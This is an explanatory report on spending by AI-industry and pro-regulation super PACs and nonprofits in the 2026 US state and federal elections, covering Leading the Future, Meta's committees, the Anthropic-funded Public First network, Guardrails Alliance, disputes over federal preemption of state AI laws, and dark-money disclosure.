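# Pro-regulation super PACs and AI industry money in the 2026 US state elections

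## Why AI money entered state elections, and how super PACs work

In the 2026 US elections, two sets of political groups spent heavily over how strictly government should regulate artificial intelligence. The industry-backed groups wanted lighter rules or one national standard, and drew most of their money from AI and technology companies, executives and investors. The pro-regulation groups said they backed candidates who favored stronger rules, and one of their main funders, Anthropic, is itself an AI company. Most of the traceable money went to races for Congress, but some went to state elections. Austin Jenkins of Pluribus News/State Affairs described a "tug-of-war" over AI rules that had reached governors' offices and state legislatures (*AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Arizona Capitol Times, August 16, 2026).

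AI-focused committees had by then spent $55.5 million on federal races, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracking project of the technology writer Molly White. For state races, Jenkins relied on the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the big technology companies, which counted more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google. That state money went largely to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Alabama and Texas also appear on Jenkins's list of the most expensive congressional contests, so AI money spent in either state may have gone to state races, such as those for governor, attorney general or the legislature, or to federal races for the US House or Senate.

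### States passed AI laws while Congress did not

The AI industry's interest in state politics is fairly new. In *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, Jenkins (2025) reported that AI companies and start-up investors had come to see state regulation as a threat. MultiState, a government affairs firm, tracked nearly 1,100 AI bills across the fifty states in 2025, and the law firm Orrick listed 163 state laws that affected AI directly or indirectly. Most states had restricted intimate or election-related deepfakes. Colorado went furthest, passing the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024.

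Two 2025 laws matter most for the spending that followed. California's SB 53 requires developers of large advanced models to set up protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack (Levy, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (KERA News, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

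State lawmakers, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that follows the California and New York model and adds an independent auditor. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, some led by Republicans and others by Democrats, passed limits on how chatbots may interact with users, especially children.

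A few officeholders could change what these laws required, or stop them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting rules and penalties before she signed it. Levy reported that Colorado lawmakers weakened the 2024 act under pressure from Governor Jared Polis. Florida's House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's "Bill of Rights" for AI, and its speaker said that President Trump had made clear the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis answered that the federal government was not acting. Companies with a stake in these outcomes had a reason to care who would hold those offices in 2027.

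### The fight over preemption

Another route for the industry was federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had both supported the idea, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium after members of both parties objected. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

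Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty separate regulatory regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws unlawfully reach beyond state borders. He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also ordered his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

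A president's power to do much of this without Congress is disputed. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House later sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement under which federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such authority.

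Accounts of the litigation do not quite match. Levy wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. In November, Broadband Breakfast mentioned two suits over Colorado's act, one by the Justice Department and one by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. No court ruled on either suit before Polis signed a milder replacement for the act in May. The White House also applied pressure outside court. In Utah, a bill modeled on California's and New York's laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed."

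During 2026, the debate in Congress shifted from whether to override state AI laws to what should replace them. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, among other duties, and included a three-year preemption clause. The draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

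A federal floor sets a national rule that every developer must meet and lets states require more, while a federal ceiling bars states from requiring more. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but still judged it net-negative as written because it would override so much state law.

The same two sponsors returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that merely use AI. In November Trahan went further, calling for "floor preemption," which would let more protective state laws survive. Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override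 state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By late November Congress had enacted none of this, so state AI laws remained in force throughout the campaign, though the next Congress might override many of them. Donors with strong views on AI rules therefore had reason to spend on both state and federal elections.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and dark money

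Most of these donors worked through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can take money from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. These rules are in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects spending reports for federal races.

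Super PACs make independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate but are not coordinated with any candidate. Because this spending is independent, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that the government has no anti-corruption interest in limiting it. A federal appeals court then reasoned in *SpeechNow v. FEC* that contributions to groups that only make such expenditures "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption," as quoted by the FEC. That ruling ended limits on those contributions in 2010.

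Super PACs must disclose their donors, but 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which are tax-exempt advocacy groups that may do some election work, generally don't have to. Election spending whose original donors are not publicly disclosed is called dark money. It often arises when one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor.

Suppose a donor named Dana Reyes gives $1 million to the Safe Machines League, a 501(c)(4). The League passes $600,000 of it to Safe Machines PAC, a super PAC, which buys television ads urging people to vote for Maria Lee for state senate. The ads are an independent expenditure as long as the PAC did not plan them with Lee's campaign. The PAC's report names the League as the donor but not Reyes, so a voter trying to find out who paid for the ads can trace the money only to the League. If Reyes had given the $600,000 directly to the super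 PAC, the report would have named her. She could also announce her gift to the League herself, as Anthropic did when it gave to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the largest pro-regulation network.

A second difficulty is that the PAC reports its spending on Lee's ads to an agency of her state, because she is running for a state senate. If she were running for the US Senate, the PAC would report to the FEC, and anyone could find the spending in one national database. States differ in what they require groups to disclose, how soon and in what form. Totals based on FEC records leave out spending reported only to the states.

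In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Any money that committee then spent on candidates for Florida office should appear in Florida's records. Because state spending is recorded separately, Jenkins needed one tracker for his federal figure and another for his state figure. The two counts use different methods, so their sum is only a rough guide.

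### Leading the Future, Meta and what divides the two sides

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with an initial commitment of $100 million. Its launch backers were Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI itself was not a launch backer. Andreessen Horowitz has provided much of the money since then. Axios found that the firm and its two founders gave all of the $25 million the main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026.

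The network took its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that counted Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors and that shares a strategist, Josh Vlasto, with Leading the Future. Fairshake's approach, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes it, was to build up a very large fund, punish candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and reward friendly ones in both parties. White, the researcher behind Tech Influence Watch, told NPR that super PACs of this kind are largely about sending a message to other candidates who might come out for or against stricter rules. (NPR discloses that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.)

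Leading the Future says it wants one national framework for AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covers three of the group's Democratic endorsements, reports that its stated main goal is to elect candidates of both parties who support federal policy, to avoid a fragmented, state-by-state approach. Its launch announcement more bluntly promised to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. The group planned from the start to run state PACs, federal PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits side by side, beginning in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, but Jenkins found that the network ended up putting most of its effort into races for Congress.

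Meta, the owner of Facebook, targeted state elections directly. One day after Leading the Future's launch, it announced a super PAC for California state candidates, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. A month later it added a national one for state-level candidates, the American Technology Excellence Project. "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future," said Brian Baker, a Republican strategist who helps run the second committee. Meta reportedly planned to spend $65 million on state races, and it joined Google in another committee for California legislative races. Most of the industry money in state elections thus came from companies outside the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which drew most of the press attention.

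CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the policy gap between Leading the Future and Public First Action is much narrower than it may appear. Both accept some guardrails, and they overlap on matters such as protecting children online. They differ most over preemption, though neither takes an absolute position. Vlasto denied that his group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First Action, has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but said that with a "comprehensive federal approach" in place, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order."

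Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act, Vlasto's example, after Hochul had cut it back, and it still spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version, out of Congress. Carson's concession depends on a federal law that does not exist. The real dispute is over how much such a law must require of AI companies before it should be allowed to override state laws, and the members of Congress who would have to write it start from very different positions. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing."

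## Public First: its four organizations and their donors

Former US representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded the Public First network in late 2025, a few months after Leading the Future appeared. They announced one new organization and two super PACs to counter what the Institute for Family Studies called the tech industry's "$100 million spending blitz" against basic AI rules. One super PAC would help Democrats who favored stricter regulation and the other Republicans, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

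In the launch statement, Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity," and Stewart of "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created." *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a Substack post by danieleth, quotes both men and argues that a second large network would change the politics of AI simply by existing. According to the post, a fight between two big super PACs draws attention to the issue, so more voters take it into account and politicians have to give more weight to voters, who want regulation, than to donors.

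When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it listed four policies that the network supports. The network wants developers of the most powerful models to show the public how they manage risks. It wants Congress to write a strong federal framework, and not to override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards. It also supports export controls on AI chips and new rules aimed at the nearest dangers, which Anthropic named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gave much the same list. The position on federal law matters most for state politics, because it commits the network to defending state AI laws only until Congress passes stronger safeguards.

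### What each organization does and discloses

Public First Action, the network's central organization, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. It runs ads about AI policy under its own name, questions candidates about their views, and gives money to the network's three super PACs. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* profile lists it as a filer of "electioneering communications," which are broadcast ads that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote. The category does not cover ads about candidates for governor.

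Tax law puts a ceiling on the nonprofit's election work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not let a 501(c)(4) make such work its "primary" activity, which most people take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. (Transformer is a publication that covers AI policy and politics.)

Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. Both make independent expenditures in federal races and report their donors and spending to the FEC. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, describes the third super PAC, Public First PAC, as the network's lead super PAC. But Public First PAC had made no independent expenditures by December 2, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign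 Finance Tracker* (2026). It raised $4.91 million by September 30 and passed nearly all of it to the other two, so adding up the three super PACs' fundraising totals counts some dollars twice.

### Following the money

The table below lists the main dated payments. The entries for Anthropic's two gifts come from its own announcements. The others come from the super PACs' federal filings, as Citation Needed and Transformer report them.

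| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 24, 2025 | Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | $50,000 |
| February 12, 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| February 17–24 | Public First Action | The three super PACs | $5.5 million |
| April 16 | Public First Action | A party super PAC | $3 million |
| May 4 | Dario Amodei | Public First PAC | $1 million |
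| June 8–11 | Four Anthropic employees | Public First PAC | $2.15 million |
| June 12 | Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $2 million |
| July 21 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

The February transfers began five days after Anthropic announced its gift. The election calendar alone could explain the timing, since the network spent money on House races in Texas and North Carolina, which held primaries in early March. But the sequence made it easy for outsiders to assume that Anthropic's money was going straight through the network to the super PACs.

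Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his $1 million as an individual, directly to a super PAC. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported the gift on July 16, ten weeks after he made it, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

Between June 8 and June 11, four of Amodei's employees also gave to Public First PAC: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000). On June 12, Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most heavily on supporting Alex Bores's run for Congress. Jobs and Democracy PAC's report lists Public First PAC as the source of that money, so readers have to check Public First PAC's report to find the original donors.

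Staff at Anthropic's competitors also gave, in smaller amounts. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to Public First PAC and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The largest named donor from outside the AI companies was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. In all, individuals gave Public First PAC about $3.9 million, about four-fifths of it from Anthropic employees.

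Super PACs must report their donors' employers, and Citation Needed groups donations by employer. Its page lists $3.15 million under "Anthropic PBC," but all of it came from Amodei and five of his staff, not the company itself. The page also describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic," which the filings do not support for the super PACs.

Most of the super PACs' money came from the nonprofit, Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by September 30, according to Transformer's tracker. Public First Action gave $15.4 million of that and Public First PAC gave $4.05 million, so nearly 94 percent came from within the Public First network.

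About $21 million of the network's election money has no named donor. The nonprofit gave $16.4 million of this to Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First PAC. The rest is an estimate of what it gave to Defending Our Values PAC, the network's Republican PAC. Citation Needed records about $7.55 million in transfers from the nonprofit to the two party PACs through mid-April. Jobs and Democracy PAC appears to have received $2.65 million of that, which leaves about $4.9 million for Defending Our Values PAC. The true total is probably higher, because Citation Needed shows Defending Our Values PAC spending $7.4 million while raising only $5.1 million.

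The group says it has raised far more than these figures show. Carson told the New York Times in February that it had raised nearly $50 million, and in April he told Axios that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. Some time before Anthropic's second gift, the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Carson attributed the surge to anger at industry super PACs that had attacked supporters of AI regulation.

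It is unclear which of the four organizations these claims cover. When Transformer asked whether Carson's February figure meant the nonprofit or the PACs, a spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer. Anthropic's July gift brings the implied total above $100 million. Federal filings account for about $25 million of that, including the nonprofit's $21 million in transfers and about $4 million from named individuals. Anthropic's announcements account for another $40 million. The only evidence for the remaining $35 million or more is the group's own statements.

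### The conditions on Anthropic's gifts

News reports in February described the first gift as campaign money. Reuters (2026) wrote that Anthropic would spend $20 million "to back U.S. political candidates" who support regulating AI. Bloomberg Government (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*.

In its announcement, Anthropic described the money as support for an organization that would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards, and did not mention any restriction. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side, and it praised Public First Action for working to fill the gap. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was paying to counter those organizations in the elections.

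The restriction became public in mid-April, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Neither the company nor the nonprofit had disclosed this before, although prominent news outlets had reported the opposite for two months. Transformer acknowledged that it had made the same assumption.

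The April answer covered only federal elections, so taken literally, the nonprofit could have spent Anthropic's money on a race for governor. Anthropic (2026) wrote on July 21, when it announced the second gift, that neither donation could be used to "influence the election of any candidate," whether for federal, state or local office. The April answer may have been narrower simply because the question concerned federal contractor law.

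By Anthropic's account, neither gift could be used to elect candidates at any level, and the February reports were wrong about what the money could fund. Press coverage had changed by July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient a "lobbying organization" and did not describe the gift as money for candidates.

Such a condition can keep a donor's money out of a super PAC if the nonprofit tracks the money separately and honors the condition. But the gift can still increase the nonprofit's election spending, because the nonprofit can use it for other work and shift its other money to elections.

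Suppose a nonprofit must keep election work below half of its spending and has $30 million from donors who set no conditions. It can spend just under $15 million on elections. If a new donor gives $20 million and forbids any election use, the nonprofit has $50 million to spend and its limit rises to just under $25 million. It can use the new gift for staff, polling and public education, and move more of the older money into elections. The gift therefore lets the nonprofit spend up to $10 million more on elections, even though none of the new donor's money goes to a super PAC.

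By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's $40 million could raise Public First Action's limit by as much as $20 million. Public records don't show whether the group used that increase, but the figures are consistent with it having kept its promise. If Carson's $50 million in February included Anthropic's gift, the nonprofit had about $30 million from other donors, far more than the $5.5 million it sent to super PACs that month.

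The line between education and electioneering is another weak point. In the spring, Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Transformer pointed out that the IRS does not necessarily treat such an ad as political activity, because the ad does not tell anyone how to vote. It could still improve viewers' opinion of Gottheimer in an election year.

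The nonprofit did more of this in the summer, when it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. At least $7 million went first to ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The group described the project as policy advocacy. Hawley's inclusion supports that description because he was not up for election in 2026, but the other three were. Whether Anthropic's money could properly pay for such ads depends on how the company and the nonprofit interpret "influence the election," which neither has explained publicly.

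Transformer concluded in April that the restriction might leave the network "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger." By then, its super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending. By October, Citation Needed had counted $23.3 million in independent expenditures, all in federal races. The network had raised election money from other sources, mostly donors it did not name.

### How the network chose candidates

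In February 2026, Public First Action said it planned to back 30 to 50 Democrats and Republicans in state and federal races. It drew up a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. The questions covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks and whistleblower protections, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. Another asked how federal and state policymakers should divide the work of governing AI, the central issue in the preemption dispute. The group told Axios that it also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

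The two state offices were sensible choices for a group that wanted to protect state AI laws. Governors sign or veto the bills, and Hochul and Polis had each pushed legislators to weaken one. Attorneys general enforce the laws and would have to defend them in court against the Justice Department. Axios did not list state legislators, who write the bills.

The network's first choices of whom to support suggest that it did not require candidates to agree with its whole program. Its Republican super PAC backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Axios described as an advocate of keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries. Its nonprofit's first ad praised bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, then a candidate for governor of Tennessee.

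Independent expenditures reached fewer candidates than planned. Citation Needed's October count covers 14 candidates, all in federal races. About 67 percent of the money supported Democrats, 28 percent supported Republicans, and 4 percent opposed Republicans. None of it opposed a Democrat. More than half of the total supported Bores. The count omits the nonprofit's policy ads and any spending it reported only to a state, so more than 14 politicians received some kind of help.

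In a comment on a Transformer article, one reader who shared the network's aims complained that it had funded "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. The reader also thought that entering hard-fought Democratic primaries had alienated possible allies on the left. Both complaints follow from the network's strategy of working inside both parties, where supporting one pro-regulation candidate often means opposing another who might have come to support regulation.

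### Dark money

The most direct criticism of the network's finances came from Transformer, a publication broadly sympathetic to AI safety. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, published in April after the first-quarter filings, called Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle that had moved at least $5.5 million to super PACs on behalf of anonymous donors. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, and its gift could not be spent on elections, so the money had to come from other donors. The group's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

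Public First compared poorly with Leading the Future, the industry network, on donor disclosure. Leading the Future's main super PAC named all its donors, while in April Public First Action was the only AI-focused 501(c)(4) that Transformer had found passing money to super PACs. Transformer also reported that Leading the Future funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors, and that Perplexity, a federal contractor, had given Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI.

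Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Rivera-Rodriguez said the group was working "to elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy." Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard."

Groups across the political spectrum do it, so he has a point, but it is a weak defense for an organization that asks AI companies to open themselves to public inspection. Transformer granted that the stakes differ, because a secretive AI developer could do far more harm than a secretive campaign donor. In both cases, though, disclosure lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. The sum at issue has grown from $5.5 million in April to about $21 million.

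### A proxy in Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI?

Critics also suspect that the network serves Anthropic's business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, help fund opposing sides, both as individuals. Transformer had complained that Brockman's personal giving let OpenAI claim to be staying out of the midterms. Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC network, made a few weeks after that complaint, raises the same problem, because Anthropic had promised that its own $40 million would stay out of elections.

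Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two camps alike, grouping Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI." The center, a nonprofit that works on election law, counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups. In its view, a handful of very rich companies and people are drowning out everyone else in the debate over how to regulate them. That objection applies to Anthropic even if every policy it favors is a good one. The objection also covers money that Anthropic says could not be used on elections, though the center is criticizing lobbying as well as campaign spending.

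Citation Needed reports a narrower charge from other critics, that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its business. Safety rules could plausibly do this because a large company can absorb the cost of following them more easily than a start-up can. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results would also have less to change than one that does not.

Anthropic answered part of this in February, writing that its policies were not for its own benefit, because effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It added that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. This exemption addresses the worry about start-ups, but not whether the rules would burden OpenAI, Google or Meta more than Anthropic.

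The July announcement provides evidence for both views. In it, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. It pointed to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, and Axios (2026) reported that concern about such models drove the decision to double the donation. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to verify developers' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and eventually slow or block dangerous models. Those powers would apply equally to Anthropic, which sells frontier models and has a great deal to lose from a law that can stop a release.

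Yet Anthropic also asked for tighter chip export controls and for action against "distillation attacks," in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures may well serve national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, so it is hard to tell how much each motive matters to the company.

In April, Anthropic formed AnthroPAC, a conventional federal committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of at most $5,000 a year each. AnthroPAC is not part of the Public First network, and many large corporations have similar committees.

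The named donors do not show whether Public First acts as a proxy for Anthropic. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta gave to its super PACs, which they probably would not have done if they saw the network as a weapon against their employers. Cohen said he gave to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" in particular had motivated him (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). But employees of the three competitors gave $305,000 in total, a tenth of what Anthropic's people gave to Public First PAC alone. The donors behind the $21 million that the nonprofit passed to the super PACs matter more, and their names are private. Until they are disclosed, neither Public First nor its critics can show whether its election money is independent of people with a stake in Anthropic.

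## Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and other pro-regulation groups

Several smaller pro-regulation groups became active alongside the Public First network during 2026. The two most active, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, used most of their announced ad money to oppose candidates. These groups publicly supported or opposed only candidates for Congress, so their known campaign spending was federal.

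*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide written for the Higher Ground Institute by its director, places the two groups in a different camp from Public First. In Gage's account, Public First's supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want both parties to take up the issue. The other camp, which she calls "AI Populists," cares most about who controls AI. It wants to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who benefits from it, and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the companies. Press reports and spending trackers usually count both camps as "pro-safety."

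### Guardrails Alliance

Progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, on June 18, 2026, alongside Guardrails Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that lobbies against the AI industry. Thomas had earlier co-founded and run UltraViolet, a gender justice organization.

The group had about $5 million at its launch and hoped to raise $15 million during the election cycle, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Blavity describes the goal as $15 million in addition to the initial $5 million. The group's super PAC and nonprofit had raised a combined $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

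Wimbish (2026) wrote in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that the new super PAC could not match the industry's spending but could show people who already disliked AI where the industry's money was going. Wimbish lists the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Movement Voter Project, UltraViolet Action and the Working Families Party among its funders. Current and former tech workers also gave.

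The unions and progressive organizations set Guardrails apart from Public First, whose named individual donors mostly work for Anthropic. Adam Green, a founding board member of Guardrails Action, told Wimbish that Anthropic "has more money but doesn't have clean hands," because it is a large AI company. Unions can criticize the whole industry without being part of it, but they have their own stake in the outcome, since AI may replace some of their members or weaken their bargaining position.

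Guardrails' first ad buy was $250,000 in support of Alex Bores, the New York legislator then running for Congress. For the general election, it announced $1.2 million in digital and streaming television ads on October 7 against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, according to Curi (2026), *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. They were Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Gage also lists two other Republicans among Guardrails' general-election targets, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina.

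Public First looks for candidates in each party who favor AI rules and spends mainly to help them, while Guardrails starts from the list of people the industry supports. Green said the aim was to "turn their volume from an asset to a liability," so that candidates would lose votes if Leading the Future supported them. He compared this to the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, where he said Elon Musk's $30 million drove Musk's opponents to the polls.

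The approach suits a small group because it is cheap. Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October and supported more than 40 candidates, while Guardrails could spend an average of $400,000 on each of its first three general-election targets. The threat would influence the other candidates on Leading the Future's list only if they noticed those attacks and believed they might be next.

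On the day of the ad announcement, Guardrails Action tried to spread the warning more widely by publishing a letter in which it told politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Candidates can avoid such an attack by making the commitment, but they have no similar option when an attack is based only on who supports them, because super PACs spend independently and a candidate cannot order one to stop.

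However, a candidate can publicly reject the support, and other organizations were asking candidates to do so. The boycott campaign QuitGPT assembled more than 50 groups, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, to ask politicians for a pledge to refuse Leading the Future's help. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* tells visitors that "ChatGPT and Palantir" run the super PAC. This overstates the companies' role, since OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder donated as individuals.

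Pressure from tech workers may have affected Leading the Future's budget more than any ad did. Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, more than twice what Guardrails had raised, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI staff. Curi describes Guardrails as instrumental in rallying tech workers, but how much it influenced Brockman's decision is unclear.

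Guardrails Alliance lists among its aims supporting candidates "at every level" who will pass meaningful AI safety rules, but none of the candidates it publicly backed or opposed in 2026 was running for state office. Its plan to shadow Leading the Future, which put most of its effort into races for Congress, helps explain this. Meta, which concentrated on state candidates, was not its main adversary.

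Gage took her spending figures from Transformer's tracker. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker relies on federal filings, so her figures would not include spending that Guardrails reported only to a state agency.

### The dispute over attacking Democrats

Gomez was the only Democrat Guardrails targeted in the general election, and the attack on him caused the most trouble within his party. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, responded in a public statement that Latino families need AI safeguards and that Gomez had been fighting for them. Curi cites the statement as part of a broader complaint from some Democrats, who warn that opposing fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

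BOLD PAC was defending Gomez, whom Politico's *Democrats’ next push to be more likable with Latinos* calls one of its leaders. In February, End Citizens United (2026), an anti-corruption group, endorsed him as one of 19 House incumbents who reject corporate PAC money. The group also joined QuitGPT's coalition against Leading the Future. Its two positions are compatible, since a candidate can refuse corporate PAC money and still benefit from a super PAC's independent ads.

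Months earlier, in April, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 allied organizations had called on five House Democrats, Gomez, Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam, to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. In their letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), the groups objected to the super PAC's ties to the Trump administration and its support for preemption, which they said would override state laws protecting children.

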